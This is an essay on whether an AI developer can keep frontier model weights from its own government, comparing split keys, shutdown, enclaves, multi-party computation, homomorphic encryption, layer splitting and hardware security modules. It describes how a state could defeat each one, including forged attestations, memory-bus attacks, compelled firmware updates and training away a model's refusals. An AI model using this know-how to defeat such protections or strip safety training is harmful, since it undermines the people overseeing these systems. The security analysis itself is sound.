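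A split key still gives the keyholders some control over a captured cluster if nobody has copied the weights. A server has to load the weights again when it restarts, and if this requires a quorum, the keyholders can refuse. If each server restarts once a month on average, most of the 1,000 servers would lose the weights within a month. But staff who can keep an ordinary cluster running can usually also copy the weights from it, so a state that plans ahead would do so in the first few days.

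### Cutting the power

The operators could switch the machines off when the agents arrive. This would clear the plaintext from memory, leaving the state no better off than if it held an archived model. Agents can force the staff in the building to turn the machines back on, but the staff can't reload the weights without a quorum of keyholders, so threatening them achieves little if the keyholders are elsewhere.

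The operators need a shutdown procedure that reaches the servers themselves, because data centres have batteries and generators that keep servers running when the mains supply is cut. With preparation, the shutdown might take only minutes, but someone must first learn of the raid, decide that it is real, accept the consequences of cutting off every customer, and be free to act. If agents enter several sites at once and go straight to the control rooms, a five-minute procedure may be too slow.

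How much warning the operators get depends on how the state acts. Hegseth's ultimatum gave Anthropic three days, ample time to shut down a cluster. Agents with a search warrant may arrive without notice. If the developer rents its machines, the state may not even need to send agents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that cloud companies can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's services through administrative interfaces. A government could order the cloud company to copy the disks, including any plaintext on them, before the developer knew anything was wrong.

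A shutdown also clears only memory, leaving decrypted files on local disks, recent checkpoints, and any copies on researchers' laptops or clusters in other cities. A developer that relies on cutting the power has to know where every plaintext copy is and keep decrypted weights off disks as far as possible. Codes that destroy the key, a more drastic measure discussed below, don't remove these copies either.

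### Copies on government systems

The United States government already has advanced models running on classified systems, and it didn't have to seize them. In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a platform cleared up to "secret" and run by Palantir, a defence software company. Scientific American reports that, by public accounts, this made Claude the first large language model inside classified systems. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* later announced custom models that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using. Anthropic says these models run on Amazon Web Services infrastructure.

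OpenAI has gone further and put weights on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported in January 2025 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to install a reasoning model there. A press account quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* says that an OpenAI representative arrived that May with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network and serves researchers from all the nuclear security laboratories. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that the model now has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons.

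The clearest evidence about who controls such copies comes from the lawsuits over Anthropic's designation. The California court found that the company can't reach a deployed model. According to the court, Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores users' prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The court also said that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it, and that the Pentagon controls when to deploy it.

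This doesn't prove that Pentagon officials can read the weights. Many of the users reach Claude through contractors and a cloud company, whose systems may let agencies send it questions without opening the weights file. At Los Alamos the weights are on the laboratory's own computer, so the laboratory's administrators seem closer to having access to the unencrypted weights, but it is unclear whether contracts or technical measures stop them from copying the weights.

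### Can the state remove a model's refusals?

Officials who can only query a model must accept whatever refusals its developer has trained into it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had a version of this problem in 2025, when the commercial Claude model it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to fix the problem.

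A state with plaintext weights can try to train the refusals away. Thiergart said in a talk that once someone has stolen the weights, they can remove the safety fine-tuning, but she did not present an experiment showing how much work this takes or whether the model loses any ability. It probably costs little compared with building a model. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe that further training of an already trained model is typically cheap and can change it greatly. Developers add refusals with methods of this kind, and a state could use the same methods to weaken them. The altered model might be less predictable, as the law firm's analysis of the Defense Production Act warned, which gives officials a reason to test it but wouldn't stop them from making it.

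A developer should not count on the model's refusals to limit what a state does with captured weights. Refusals are more useful if the state can run the model but can't alter it.

### Training a successor

A state that can't decrypt the weights may still be able to produce a similar set. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new training method or a better way to select data. Companies can lock weights in a few secure places, but insights are scattered through code, documents, conversations and employees' memories, so encrypting the weights doesn't hide the insights.

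The RAND researchers argue that some insights are strategically more valuable than any single model. Stolen weights give a thief one model to use immediately, but knowledge of how to train such models can be applied to several generations. A stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to follow it, however.

That condition would stop many thieves, but a home state that takes over the whole company gets all three: the computers, the training data, and staff it can order to keep working. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include extortion and military takeover among 44 ways to obtain insights, but they study theft and leakage, so their list is a poor guide to how productive a commandeered company would be.

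Forcing engineers to do research is harder than forcing them to copy weights. One frightened engineer can hand over a file in an afternoon, but training a new model can take months and requires many people to solve problems that no outsider could solve for them. Those people have chances to work slowly, conceal what they know or resign. The state might replace them with engineers from other companies, who could learn a good deal from the seized code and documents.

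The state would also benefit from a cluster that it could run but not copy. Officials could ask the captured model huge numbers of questions and train a new model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The RAND researchers cite distillation from reasoning models as one of the innovations that helped the Chinese company DeepSeek compete with leading American models while using much less computing power.

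A state that waits would also need less computing power to match a locked model. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend continued, a state could match the locked model two years later with about an eighth of the original computing power. It would still be behind the leading developers, who would have built better models by then. In that case, the split key would have protected a temporary lead, which may be what the developer cares about most if it fears that the state will act in a particular crisis.

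The state may also not need a successor. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". If a competitor sells a model that is nearly as good and accepts the government's terms, officials have little reason to spend months rebuilding the one that Anthropic withheld.

### Models the state does not yet have

Threshold custody can still protect a model that isn't running anywhere. The best candidates are archived models, especially any that the developer withheld as too dangerous to release. Nobody needs to query such a model every day, so the developer can leave the machines off and require a full quorum to unlock the weights each time. Retired models are just as easy to lock away, but a state has less reason to want them if better ones are available.

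A finished model awaiting release can have the same protection if the developer has cleared the plaintext left over from training. This period may be short, because once the company's own staff start using the model, it is running and a raider can look for it in memory.

Future versions give the developer more lasting leverage. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of a July 2026 hearing, reports that a government lawyer said the Pentagon needs access to the latest models and has to install each update on its own systems. The California court found that Anthropic can't update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement. Each new version is therefore a separate set of weights that the developer must deliver, and keyholders can leave the government with the old version by refusing to unlock the new one.

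How much that refusal hurts the government depends on how fast the old model falls behind and whether competitors will supply newer ones. A state that had taken the weights by force would also have to do without support from the developer's engineers or compel them to provide it. In March 2026 Anthropic offered to keep supplying the Pentagon with models and engineering support during the transition to other suppliers.

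## Can a model be run without giving its weights to whoever holds the machines?

An ordinary server needs the weights in plaintext to run a model, but two methods can avoid giving all the weights to whoever holds the machines. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, which the machine's operator should be unable to read. Alternatively, several parties can run a model together without any of them ever having all the weights.

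Confidential computing already works at close to normal speed, but the makers of the main server processors don't promise that it will withstand someone with physical access to the machine. Cryptographic methods rely less on hardware but are far too slow for a frontier model.

### From encrypted file to answer

Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or enclave. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, even the server's operating system can't read an enclave's memory, and nobody can attach debugging tools to it. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running inside. Intel and AMD build enclaves into server processors under names such as SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA added similar protection to its AI chips with the H100.

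In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, a key management service releases the weight key to an enclave that passes its checks. A developer who wants people to make that decision could give the job to a quorum of keyholders. An unlocking would then go like this:

1. An ordinary program on the server copies the encrypted weights into the enclave. The operator can see the file but can't decrypt it.
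2. The enclave creates a temporary public key and a matching private key, which never leaves the enclave.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code in the enclave and signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key.
4. Each keyholder checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the keyholders approved. The statement must also include a random number that the keyholder has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
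5. If everything matches, enough keyholders lock their shares with the enclave's public key and send them. The enclave opens the shares, rebuilds the weight key and decrypts the weights.
6. Users' questions go in, the model runs, and only its answers come out.

The whole key therefore never appears in an ordinary computer's memory, which avoids the main weakness of recombining shares. Attestation also gives the keyholders some evidence of where their shares are going. Without it, they couldn't tell the developer's server from a government's imitation of it.

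A large model runs on AI chips, so the protection has to extend to them. Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* how NVIDIA did this. The factory burns a private identity key into each chip and destroys every other copy. The chip uses this key to authenticate its attestations, which an NVIDIA online service compares with the approved measurements. Data travels between the processor and the AI chip encrypted, and the encryption changes with every message, so identical data looks different each time it is sent.

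The slowdown seems to be small, though the evidence comes from the vendor. NVIDIA reports minimal overhead in its own tests of the Qwen 3.5 model on Blackwell, the generation after the H100. For the newer Vera Rubin system, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises near-unencrypted performance across a whole rack of chips. Protection across many chips matters for large models, but NVIDIA has sometimes given up security for speed here. In one multi-chip mode, it removed the encryption from the links between chips.

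### Using a captured enclave

An attestation identifies the hardware and the code, but not who is in the building or who is querying the model. If state agents take over a data centre where enclaves are already running, they can query the model even if they can't copy its weights.

The developer could limit use of a running model by programming the enclave to stop after a certain number of answers unless a quorum of keyholders renews its permission. A count is safer than a time limit, since the operator may control the clock. The keyholders could then veto continued use as well as restarts. However, they would need to be available every day or week, which increases the risk of a lockout.

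The enclave's program also has to be trustworthy, because it handles the plaintext weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties audit the source code and that the build be reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same program. Each keyholder, or an expert he trusts, can then confirm that the fingerprint in step 4 belongs to the audited code. Without this check, a compromised build computer could insert a function that exports the weights.

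### Weights that the developer can't read either

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the weights of the most dangerous models might be "not directly accessible even to the model owner". This would help protect them from a home state, which can order the owner's engineers to hand over whatever they can reach.

To meet this standard, the developer has to train the model inside an enclave from the start or destroy every plaintext copy left over from training. Fine-tuning, testing and research into the model's internal workings also have to take place inside an enclave, using programs that return results without revealing the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover the design of confidential training in their paper.

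Someone must also decide which programs may run in the enclave. If the chief executive can approve new enclave code alone, a state can make him approve a program that copies the weights out. The developer would need to require a quorum for every code change as well as every key release, and the people approving the code would have to understand it.

Storing the key raises another problem. For models at its two highest security levels, RAND wants an enclave to generate the key and keep it inside. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that some enclaves have no permanent storage, so a key service inside one might have to stay on indefinitely. To solve this, the enclave could act as the dealer, generating the key, splitting it, and encrypting each share for a different keyholder before anyone outside had seen the key. The developer could then recover from a power cut without giving any one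 person the key.

### Physical attacks on protected processors

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory.

According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the WireTap attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract a key that SGX uses for attestation. Battering RAM, an active attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, can read and change memory that SGX should protect, as Intel acknowledges. KU Leuven said that the device used in the attack costs less than 50 euros and that it also works against AMD's SEV.

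Both were specific to an older generation of Intel servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on Intel's SGX and TDX and on AMD's SEV-SNP in newer servers, which use DDR5, the current type of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues estimate that their results affect nearly all server enclaves on commercially available hardware. An earlier study had put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

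| Attack | Products affected | What the researchers obtained | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on older servers | An attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on older servers, AMD SEV | Access to protected memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP on newer servers | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program protected by AMD | Under $1,000 |

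WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted pattern, so an observer can learn from repetitions without decrypting anything. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers avoided this, but Intel changed the method to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it can't correct the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

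A stolen attestation key is especially dangerous for threshold custody because whoever has it can make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave, and keyholders who followed step 4 exactly would send their shares to that computer. Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting an AI chip in a different computer as their own, while running the actual workload with no protection. If the keyholders accept any genuine Intel processor, a state can extract a key from a server it has bought, without attacking the developer's machines.

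The keyholders can block this attack by accepting only listed processors that the developer is known to own. The state would then have to extract the key from one of those processors, all of which it would have after a raid.

None of the three teams reported copying a language model out of an AI chip. The H100's memory is in the same package as the chip, so a device between a server's processor and its memory modules doesn't reach it. This makes the unencrypted weights harder to read directly, but it doesn't help if the keyholders have been tricked into sending the key to an unprotected machine.

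A raid isn't always necessary. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes a 2026 attack that uses only software. It lets a malicious cloud operator read and change memory protected by SEV-SNP and forge attestations, and it succeeded every time. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws once they know about them, but a state may find one first and keep it secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security analysis of NVIDIA's part of the system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

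### Why the makers exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD didn't treat these physical attacks as defects. Intel responded to the TEE.fail attack in *TEE.fail* (2025), repeating that such attacks were outside the scope of its protection. AMD announced no mitigations, for the same reason, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to another attack, reported by researchers from KU Leuven and other universities. Intel did recommend an optional setting on newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

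The companies designed these products mainly for customers who rent computers from a cloud company. These customers worry about hackers, other customers on the same machine, and dishonest administrators working remotely. The cloud company's locks, cameras and guards are supposed to prevent physical attacks. Stronger memory encryption would also take up memory or slow the processor, and most customers would rather keep the memory and speed.

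Nertney says NVIDIA's H100 should resist "basic" physical attacks, including interposers on memory and on the connection to the AI chip, but excludes "sophisticated" ones. However, the H100 relies on the server's processor for part of its protection, and Intel and AMD don't promise that the processor's memory will resist basic physical attacks.

A state that seizes a data centre is the kind of attacker that chip makers exclude from their threat models. It has the machines, controls the guards, and can easily afford the attack equipment and identical hardware to practise on. After TEE.fail, some enclave operators began to verify that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre. This check helps against a hobbyist with a server at home, but not against a government that has taken over the data centre.

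To fit a device between the processor and its memory, the state's technicians would still normally have to switch the server off, which clears the weights. The H100 also wipes its temporary keys and its memory when it resets. The technicians would then need a quorum of keyholders to load the weights again. The state would do better to tamper with a few servers before the raid, perhaps with the cloud company's help, and wait for the keyholders to approve a routine restart.

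### What the SL5 standard asks for

Security Level 5, or SL5, is the highest of RAND's five levels, intended for models that the most capable states might try to steal. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a first draft of detailed requirements in March 2026. It asks for AI chips that do the following:

- control access to their own memory, so that the server's processor can't read it even if an attacker controls the server
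- store their keys in a dedicated component that the server can't reach
- encrypt everything that passes between chips
- run only code with an approved signature
- resist physical tampering wherever data exists in plaintext, and perhaps erase it when they detect an attack

The draft also addresses the risk that an attacker could combine several operations, each permitted on its own, to move the weights out. To prevent this, the chip would need to check the order of operations, or accept only larger blocks of code that experts have shown can't leak data in any combination.

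Current products don't meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on an enclave in the server's processor. This dependence is a weakness because the TEE.fail attack breaks the processor's enclave without touching the AI chip. Commercial products also don't claim to protect against physical attacks, and they lack a defence against combined operations. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the dependence on the server's processor, but it is a prototype.

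Hardware features take years to develop, so the draft urges AI companies to approach chip makers while new chips are still being designed. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 but leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the current path, AI developers will probably start automating AI research before they reach SL5.

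A chip that met the standard would make it much harder for a home state to get the weights, but the standard was designed against a different adversary. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation by a hostile state with the equivalent of 1,000 people and up to $1 billion, and they treat the developer's own government as a possible helper. They suggest it might help vet staff, supply encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency, or give access to trusted chip factories. Each kind of help would give a home state another way to get the weights. The draft also requires chips to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which makes the manufacturer's signing keys a target, as discussed below.

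### Enclosures that respond to tampering

A stronger defence against physical attack is a sealed case that destroys its secrets when someone opens it. Designers can wrap the electronics in a mesh of fine wires connected to a battery-powered circuit, which erases the keys if a drill or saw breaks a wire. Some HSMs already work this way, with results discussed below.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed extending the idea to AI chips in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Their design, FlexHEG, puts an AI chip in a secure enclosure with a second processor that monitors how the chip is used. They wanted countries to be able to verify one another's promises about AI development, so the enclosure has to resist tampering by the government of the country where the chip is located. A developer faces the same problem with its home state.

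If a FlexHEG enclosure held the weights and the temporary keys, agents who opened it would find an erased chip. If they left it closed, they could still query the model through its normal connections until it needed a restart, unless the second processor enforced a limit.

Building such enclosures for a data centre would be much harder than building them for HSMs. A modern AI chip produces about a kilowatt of heat, so coolant or a large heat sink has to pass through the barrier. The case also has to protect the fast links to other chips. Technicians couldn't open a case to replace a faulty part without destroying its contents, and a false alarm would take part of the service offline. A state with thousands of identical cases could ruin hundreds while learning how to open one. FlexHEG is still a proposal, and a developer can't yet buy a data centre full of such machines.

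### Multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from numbers that none of them knows. Running a model consists largely of multiplications, so a single multiplication can show how the method works.

Suppose a weight is 7 and the input is 5. As with Shamir's shares, the parties keep only remainders, this time after division by 101. The developer splits the weight into two random-looking shares, 60 and 48, which add up to 108 and so leave a remainder of 7. Party A multiplies its share by 5 and gets 300, which leaves 98. Party B does the same and gets 240, which leaves 38. The two results add up to 136, which leaves 35, or 7 times 5, and neither party has learned that the weight is 7.

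In a real model, the input to most layers has to stay secret as well, because someone who knew enough inputs and outputs could work out the weights. Before the parties can multiply two secret numbers, they need shares of two random numbers, say 20 and 30, and of their product, 600. They then reveal only the weight minus 20, which is −13, and the input minus 30, which is −25. Nobody can work out the weight or the input from these differences, because nobody knows the random numbers. The answer is 600 − 13 × 30 − 25 × 20 + 13 × 25, which again equals 35, and each party can calculate its share of this sum.

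The parties have to exchange messages for every layer, and many more for the steps between the multiplications, such as comparing numbers. In 2023, Dong and colleagues reported in *PUMA* that three parties needed about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 200-token paragraph would take almost 17 hours. *SIGMA* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) cut the time for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model to less than a minute by using graphics chips and doing much of the work in advance. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a trillion-parameter model would need about an hour per token at SIGMA's speed. Faster systems may have appeared since, but they would have to be many times faster to make a model of that size practical.

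Even a fast version would have a serious weakness against a home state. If both parties' machines are in that country, the state can seize them together and combine the shares to recover the weights. These shares are also much harder to hide than the shares of a split key, because each has to be kept on a running cluster.

But this is an n-of-n scheme, so one operator can defeat the state by erasing its shares in time or refusing to take part.

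### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets one computer calculate directly on encrypted numbers. A toy version, far too weak for real use, again uses 101, this time as the secret key. To encrypt a number, the key's owner adds a random multiple of 101. The weight 7 becomes 7 + 23 × 101 = 2,330, and the input 5 becomes 5 + 14 × 101 = 1,419.

A computer without the key multiplies the two encrypted numbers and gets 3,306,270. The owner divides this by 101 and finds a remainder of 35. The computer never holds the unencrypted weight, input or answer.

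Secure versions also add a little random error to each number. The error grows with every multiplication and would eventually make the answer unusable, so the computer must regularly run a computationally heavy procedure to reduce it. The encrypted numbers are also much larger than the originals. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concluded that the method isn't ready for frontier-size models. Many demonstrations also protect only the user's question and leave the weights in plaintext on the server, which wouldn't help here.

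If homomorphic encryption became fast enough, it would suit threshold custody better than any other method. A state that seized every machine running the model would have only encrypted weights, and it couldn't read the model's answers without the key. The keyholders could hold that key in shares and decrypt only answers, using the threshold decryption described earlier. But a language model produces its answer one token at a time, so a quorum would have to take part in every token. In practice the keyholders' computers would do this automatically. A state could seize those computers too, and if it got enough shares it could decrypt the weights, because the same key decrypts both the answers and the weights.

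### Splitting the layers

An approach that takes less computation is to give each party some of the model's layers. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by 7 and then by 3. Party A has the 7 and party B has the 3. Given an input of 5, party A calculates 35 and sends it to party B, which calculates 105. Each party works with plaintext weights at full speed, but neither has the whole model.

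Only the intermediate results have to travel between the parties, and for each token these are tiny compared with the weights. Distance still slows each answer. If a round trip between the sites takes 80 milliseconds, they can't generate a single answer faster than about 12 tokens per second. They can keep their chips busy by working on many users' questions at once.

The protection is weaker than encryption. In the example, party A knows it sent 35, so if it sees the final answer of 105, it can work out that party B's weight is 3. Real layers have millions or billions of weights, so an attacker can't solve for them this easily. But he can replace the missing layers with new, random ones and train them until the model works again.

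Martic, Leike and colleagues tested how difficult it is to rebuild the missing parts of a split model in their 2018 paper on model splitting. They removed parts of networks trained on image recognition and video games, gave the attacker the remaining parts and the training data, and measured how much training it took to restore the original performance. The difficulty depended more on which layers were missing, and of what kind, than on how many parameters they contained. Rebuilding was harder for the game-playing systems, because the attacker had the game but no record of how the trained system had played it.

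These networks were tiny by current standards, so the results don't show how much training it would take to rebuild half of a frontier language model. They assume the attacker has the training data, which is realistic for a home state that has taken over the company. The state would probably have to train for a while, but much less than starting from nothing would take. If the intact service were still running, the state could also use distillation to train the missing layers.

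A newer method, described in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long et al., 2025), makes it harder to collect the pieces one at a time. It changes the layers on both sides of each boundary at regular intervals, in ways that cancel out. In the tiny network, party A could double its weight to 14 while party B halves its weight to 1.5. The answer is still 105, but a thief who took the 7 last week and the 1.5 today would get 52.5. In tests on language models with about a billion parameters or fewer, the method added little delay, and repairing a model assembled from mismatched pieces took more than half as much training data as starting again.

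This resembles refreshing the shares of a key, and simultaneous seizure defeats both. A state that raids both sites on the same morning gets 14 and 1.5, which are compatible, so the term "unextractable" applies only to a participant who controls some of the machines, not to a government that controls them all.

### What a developer can use now

| Method | Speed with a frontier model | What a state has after seizing every machine |
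|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Close to normal, according to NVIDIA | Use of the model until a restart, and a chance to extract the weights |
| Multi-party computation | Far too slow | All the shares, which together give the weights |
| Homomorphic encryption | Far too slow | Encrypted weights, and answers it can't read without the key |
| Split layers | Usable, but slower over long distances | All the layers in plaintext |

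Confidential computing is the only method that can protect a whole frontier model in daily use today. It would stop an administrator from simply copying the weights off a running server, and agents who arrived unprepared might get only the model's answers. A state should expect to break it if it has enough time, identical machines to practise on and some way to get the weights loaded again. Nobody has published a test of how long that would take with a large model, so a developer can't promise its keyholders a particular number of days.

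Splitting the model's layers across machines could add to the delay if some of the machines were beyond the state's reach. A raid would then yield only part of the model, and the state would have to rebuild the rest. If all the machines are in one country, splitting adds little, because the state would only have to raid several buildings at once.

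## Can seized security modules, or their makers, be made to give up the key?

A state that seizes a hardware security module (HSM) probably can't extract the key within days unless it has the credentials or knows of an unpatched flaw. With months to work and the maker's help, its chances are much better. An HSM with a card quorum holds the whole weight key, so the state has to defeat only the casing or the software. The maker wrote that software and can usually replace it.

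### What protects a seized module

Many HSMs keep their keys encrypted in ordinary storage and hold the master key that decrypts them in a small protected memory. If sensors detect someone opening the case, a circuit erases the master key, which takes only a moment because the key is short. The remaining keys can then no longer be decrypted.

The keyholders' credentials give separate protection. Each keyholder has a card and a PIN, and a card locks after a fixed number of wrong guesses. Suppose agents seize five cards in a 5-of-7 scheme but don't know the PINs. If each PIN has six random digits and each card allows ten guesses, the chance of unlocking a given card is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of unlocking all five is 1 in 10^25, so the agents would do better to question the keyholders.

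Retry limits stop only an attacker who has to go through the software that counts guesses. A laboratory that can read the module's memory directly doesn't need the cards. A designer can reduce this risk by splitting a second key across the cards and using it to encrypt the weight key before storing the weight key in the module. A laboratory that opens the module between unlockings then finds only the encrypted weight key.

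### What certification tests

The US federal standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. According to a summary by the security testing company atsec (2019), Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, such as a broken seal. Level 3 adds sensors on covers and doors, a strong enclosure or coating, and protection against probes. Level 4 requires a tamper-responding envelope and multi-factor authentication, so a PIN or card alone is not enough.

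Attackers can also make electronics misbehave by exposing them to extreme temperatures or voltages. At Level 3, a manufacturer can build in protection against such conditions or show by testing that the module stays secure. Level 4 requires built-in protection, and atsec (2024) adds that the module must guard against deliberately induced faults. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that at Level 4 the whole enclosure must detect and respond to tampering.

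Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* calls Level 4 the only level meant for places where physical security can't be guaranteed. Utimaco has an interest in this claim because it sells hardware security modules, but a data centre under seizure is clearly such a place. The SL5 draft specifies only Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. Thiergart and colleagues note that the National Security Agency certifies stronger devices, but a developer needs the government's cooperation to get them.

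A certificate shows that a particular version of a module met a list of requirements, but not how long the module would resist attack in a state's laboratory.

### Published failures

Researchers at Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, extracted every key from a major vendor's hardware security module (HSM). They controlled the server that contained the module but had no credentials for the module itself. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) reports that they found 14 vulnerabilities and bypassed the firmware signature check, which let them install a backdoor that survived later updates. The vendor has since fixed the flaws. Surdhar (2019), in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, identifies the vendor as Thales/Gemalto, a competitor of his employer, Entrust. Ledger doesn't say whether the module was certified.

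In 2001, Richard Clayton and Mike Bond of Cambridge University extracted keys from an IBM 4758, even though its hardware had been certified at Level 4, the highest level, under an earlier version of the standard. They used about $1,000 of equipment and one authorised insider's access, without opening the case. They exploited a weakness in the module's banking software, which the certificate didn't cover.

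A 2024 attack by Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab depended more on physical possession. He extracted a secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small security token that a keyholder might carry. The flaw was in software from the chip maker Infineon and had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level certification evaluations.

In 2025, penetration testers with physical access broke into an Entrust nShield appliance, a server with an HSM card inside. According to Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory* (August 28, 2025), they didn't reach the card or its keys. But *CVE-2025-59703 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, says an attacker could reach the appliance's internal parts without leaving evidence of tampering. State agents could therefore tamper with an appliance before a raid, and the owner could keep using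 it without knowing. Entrust has issued an update, and points out that its modules are meant for physically secure sites.

Researchers seldom publish attacks on HSMs because, according to Ledger, the devices are expensive and kept in secure locations, and few security teams examine them. The lack of a published attack on a developer's HSM model is therefore only weak evidence that the model is secure.

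### A laboratory with unlimited time

A state laboratory can buy dozens of identical modules and destroy them while it develops a way to extract the key. It doesn't need to touch the seized module until the method works. Meanwhile, it can keep the seized module powered so that the battery doesn't run down, and wait for someone to discover a new flaw. The seized module won't receive the update that fixes that flaw.

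The developer's backups give the laboratory more attempts. A company that relies on an HSM normally keeps the same key in several modules, because a single module failure would otherwise lock it out. Suppose the laboratory has a 20 percent chance of success with each module and ruins the module whenever it fails. With four modules, its chance of extracting the key from at least one is about 59 percent, if the attempts are independent.

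Delay helps the developer because a locked model loses value as competitors release better ones. If extraction takes two years, the scheme has failed to keep the plaintext weights from the state, but it may have delayed access for as long as the model mattered.

### Why an HSM can't keep the weights to itself

Hardware security modules (HSMs) work well for signing keys because they sign documents without releasing the key, so a thief who loses access to the module can't sign anything more. But decrypting model weights even once gives the thief a permanent copy.

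An HSM is also far too small to run a large model. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes and needs roughly 2 trillion arithmetic operations for each token, while an HSM has a modest processor for handling short keys. It can therefore either release the weight key to a more powerful machine or decrypt the weights itself and send them out. The second option would take about five and a half hours at 100 megabytes per second.

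In either case, another machine ends up with the plaintext weights. If agents arrive after the keyholders have presented their cards, while the module is still accepting requests, they can use it to decrypt the weights. The casing and the certificate don't prevent this, because decrypting on request is the module's normal function. The module can restrict this by releasing the key only to an enclave, but then the keyholders also depend on the enclave's maker.

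### What a supplier can do without the keyholders

| Supplier's power | How the state gets in | Which test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signing firmware | New software ignores the card quorum or exports the key | Plaintext and use, and secrecy if the change looks like a routine update |
| Certifying enclaves | Keyholders send their shares to an impostor | Plaintext, use and secrecy |
| Changing a cloud key policy | The key service decrypts for the state's machine | Plaintext, use, speed and secrecy |
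| Administering machines remotely | The supplier copies disks or keeps the service running | Use and speed, and plaintext if it lies outside an enclave |

A module that accepts only firmware signed by its maker keeps out a thief's software, but it also lets the maker change how the module protects its keys. Surdhar says the keys that verify Entrust's firmware belong solely to the company, which protects them in offline HSMs. Entrust's modules also block downgrades to older versions with known flaws, which would help against a laboratory trying to break into a seized module. Neither measure helps if a government orders Entrust to sign a new version. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a module erases its keys during an update and whether the update requires the keyholders' cards.

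AI chips that follow the SL5 draft have the same weakness. Thiergart and colleagues warn that altered firmware can disable memory isolation, attestation and encryption.

**Attestation root keys.** Keyholders who send their shares to an enclave rely on the private key that the chip maker uses to certify its processors, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that this key must never leak. A state that compels the chip maker to sign a false attestation doesn't need to tamper with a processor the way the TEE.fail researchers did. The keyholders' list of accepted processors stops this attack only if it records each chip's public key, so that they can reject an impostor even if it has a valid new certificate. They would then have to update the list whenever the developer replaced a chip.

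**Cloud key policies.** A cloud company's key service may be set to decrypt the weight key only for a particular enclave. If the company can change that setting, it can also have the key decrypted for a machine that belongs to the state. Amazon says its Nitro system prevents its own operators from accessing customers' machines, and a third party has reviewed the design. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find such restrictions hard to verify, and the review doesn't oblige Amazon to keep the current design.

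A supplier that remotely manages the developer's machines can copy their disks, restore a backup elsewhere, or keep a service running after the developer has asked to stop it. Access to the server can also be enough to attack an HSM inside it if the module has flaws like the ones Ledger found.

### Four cases of compelled or compromised suppliers

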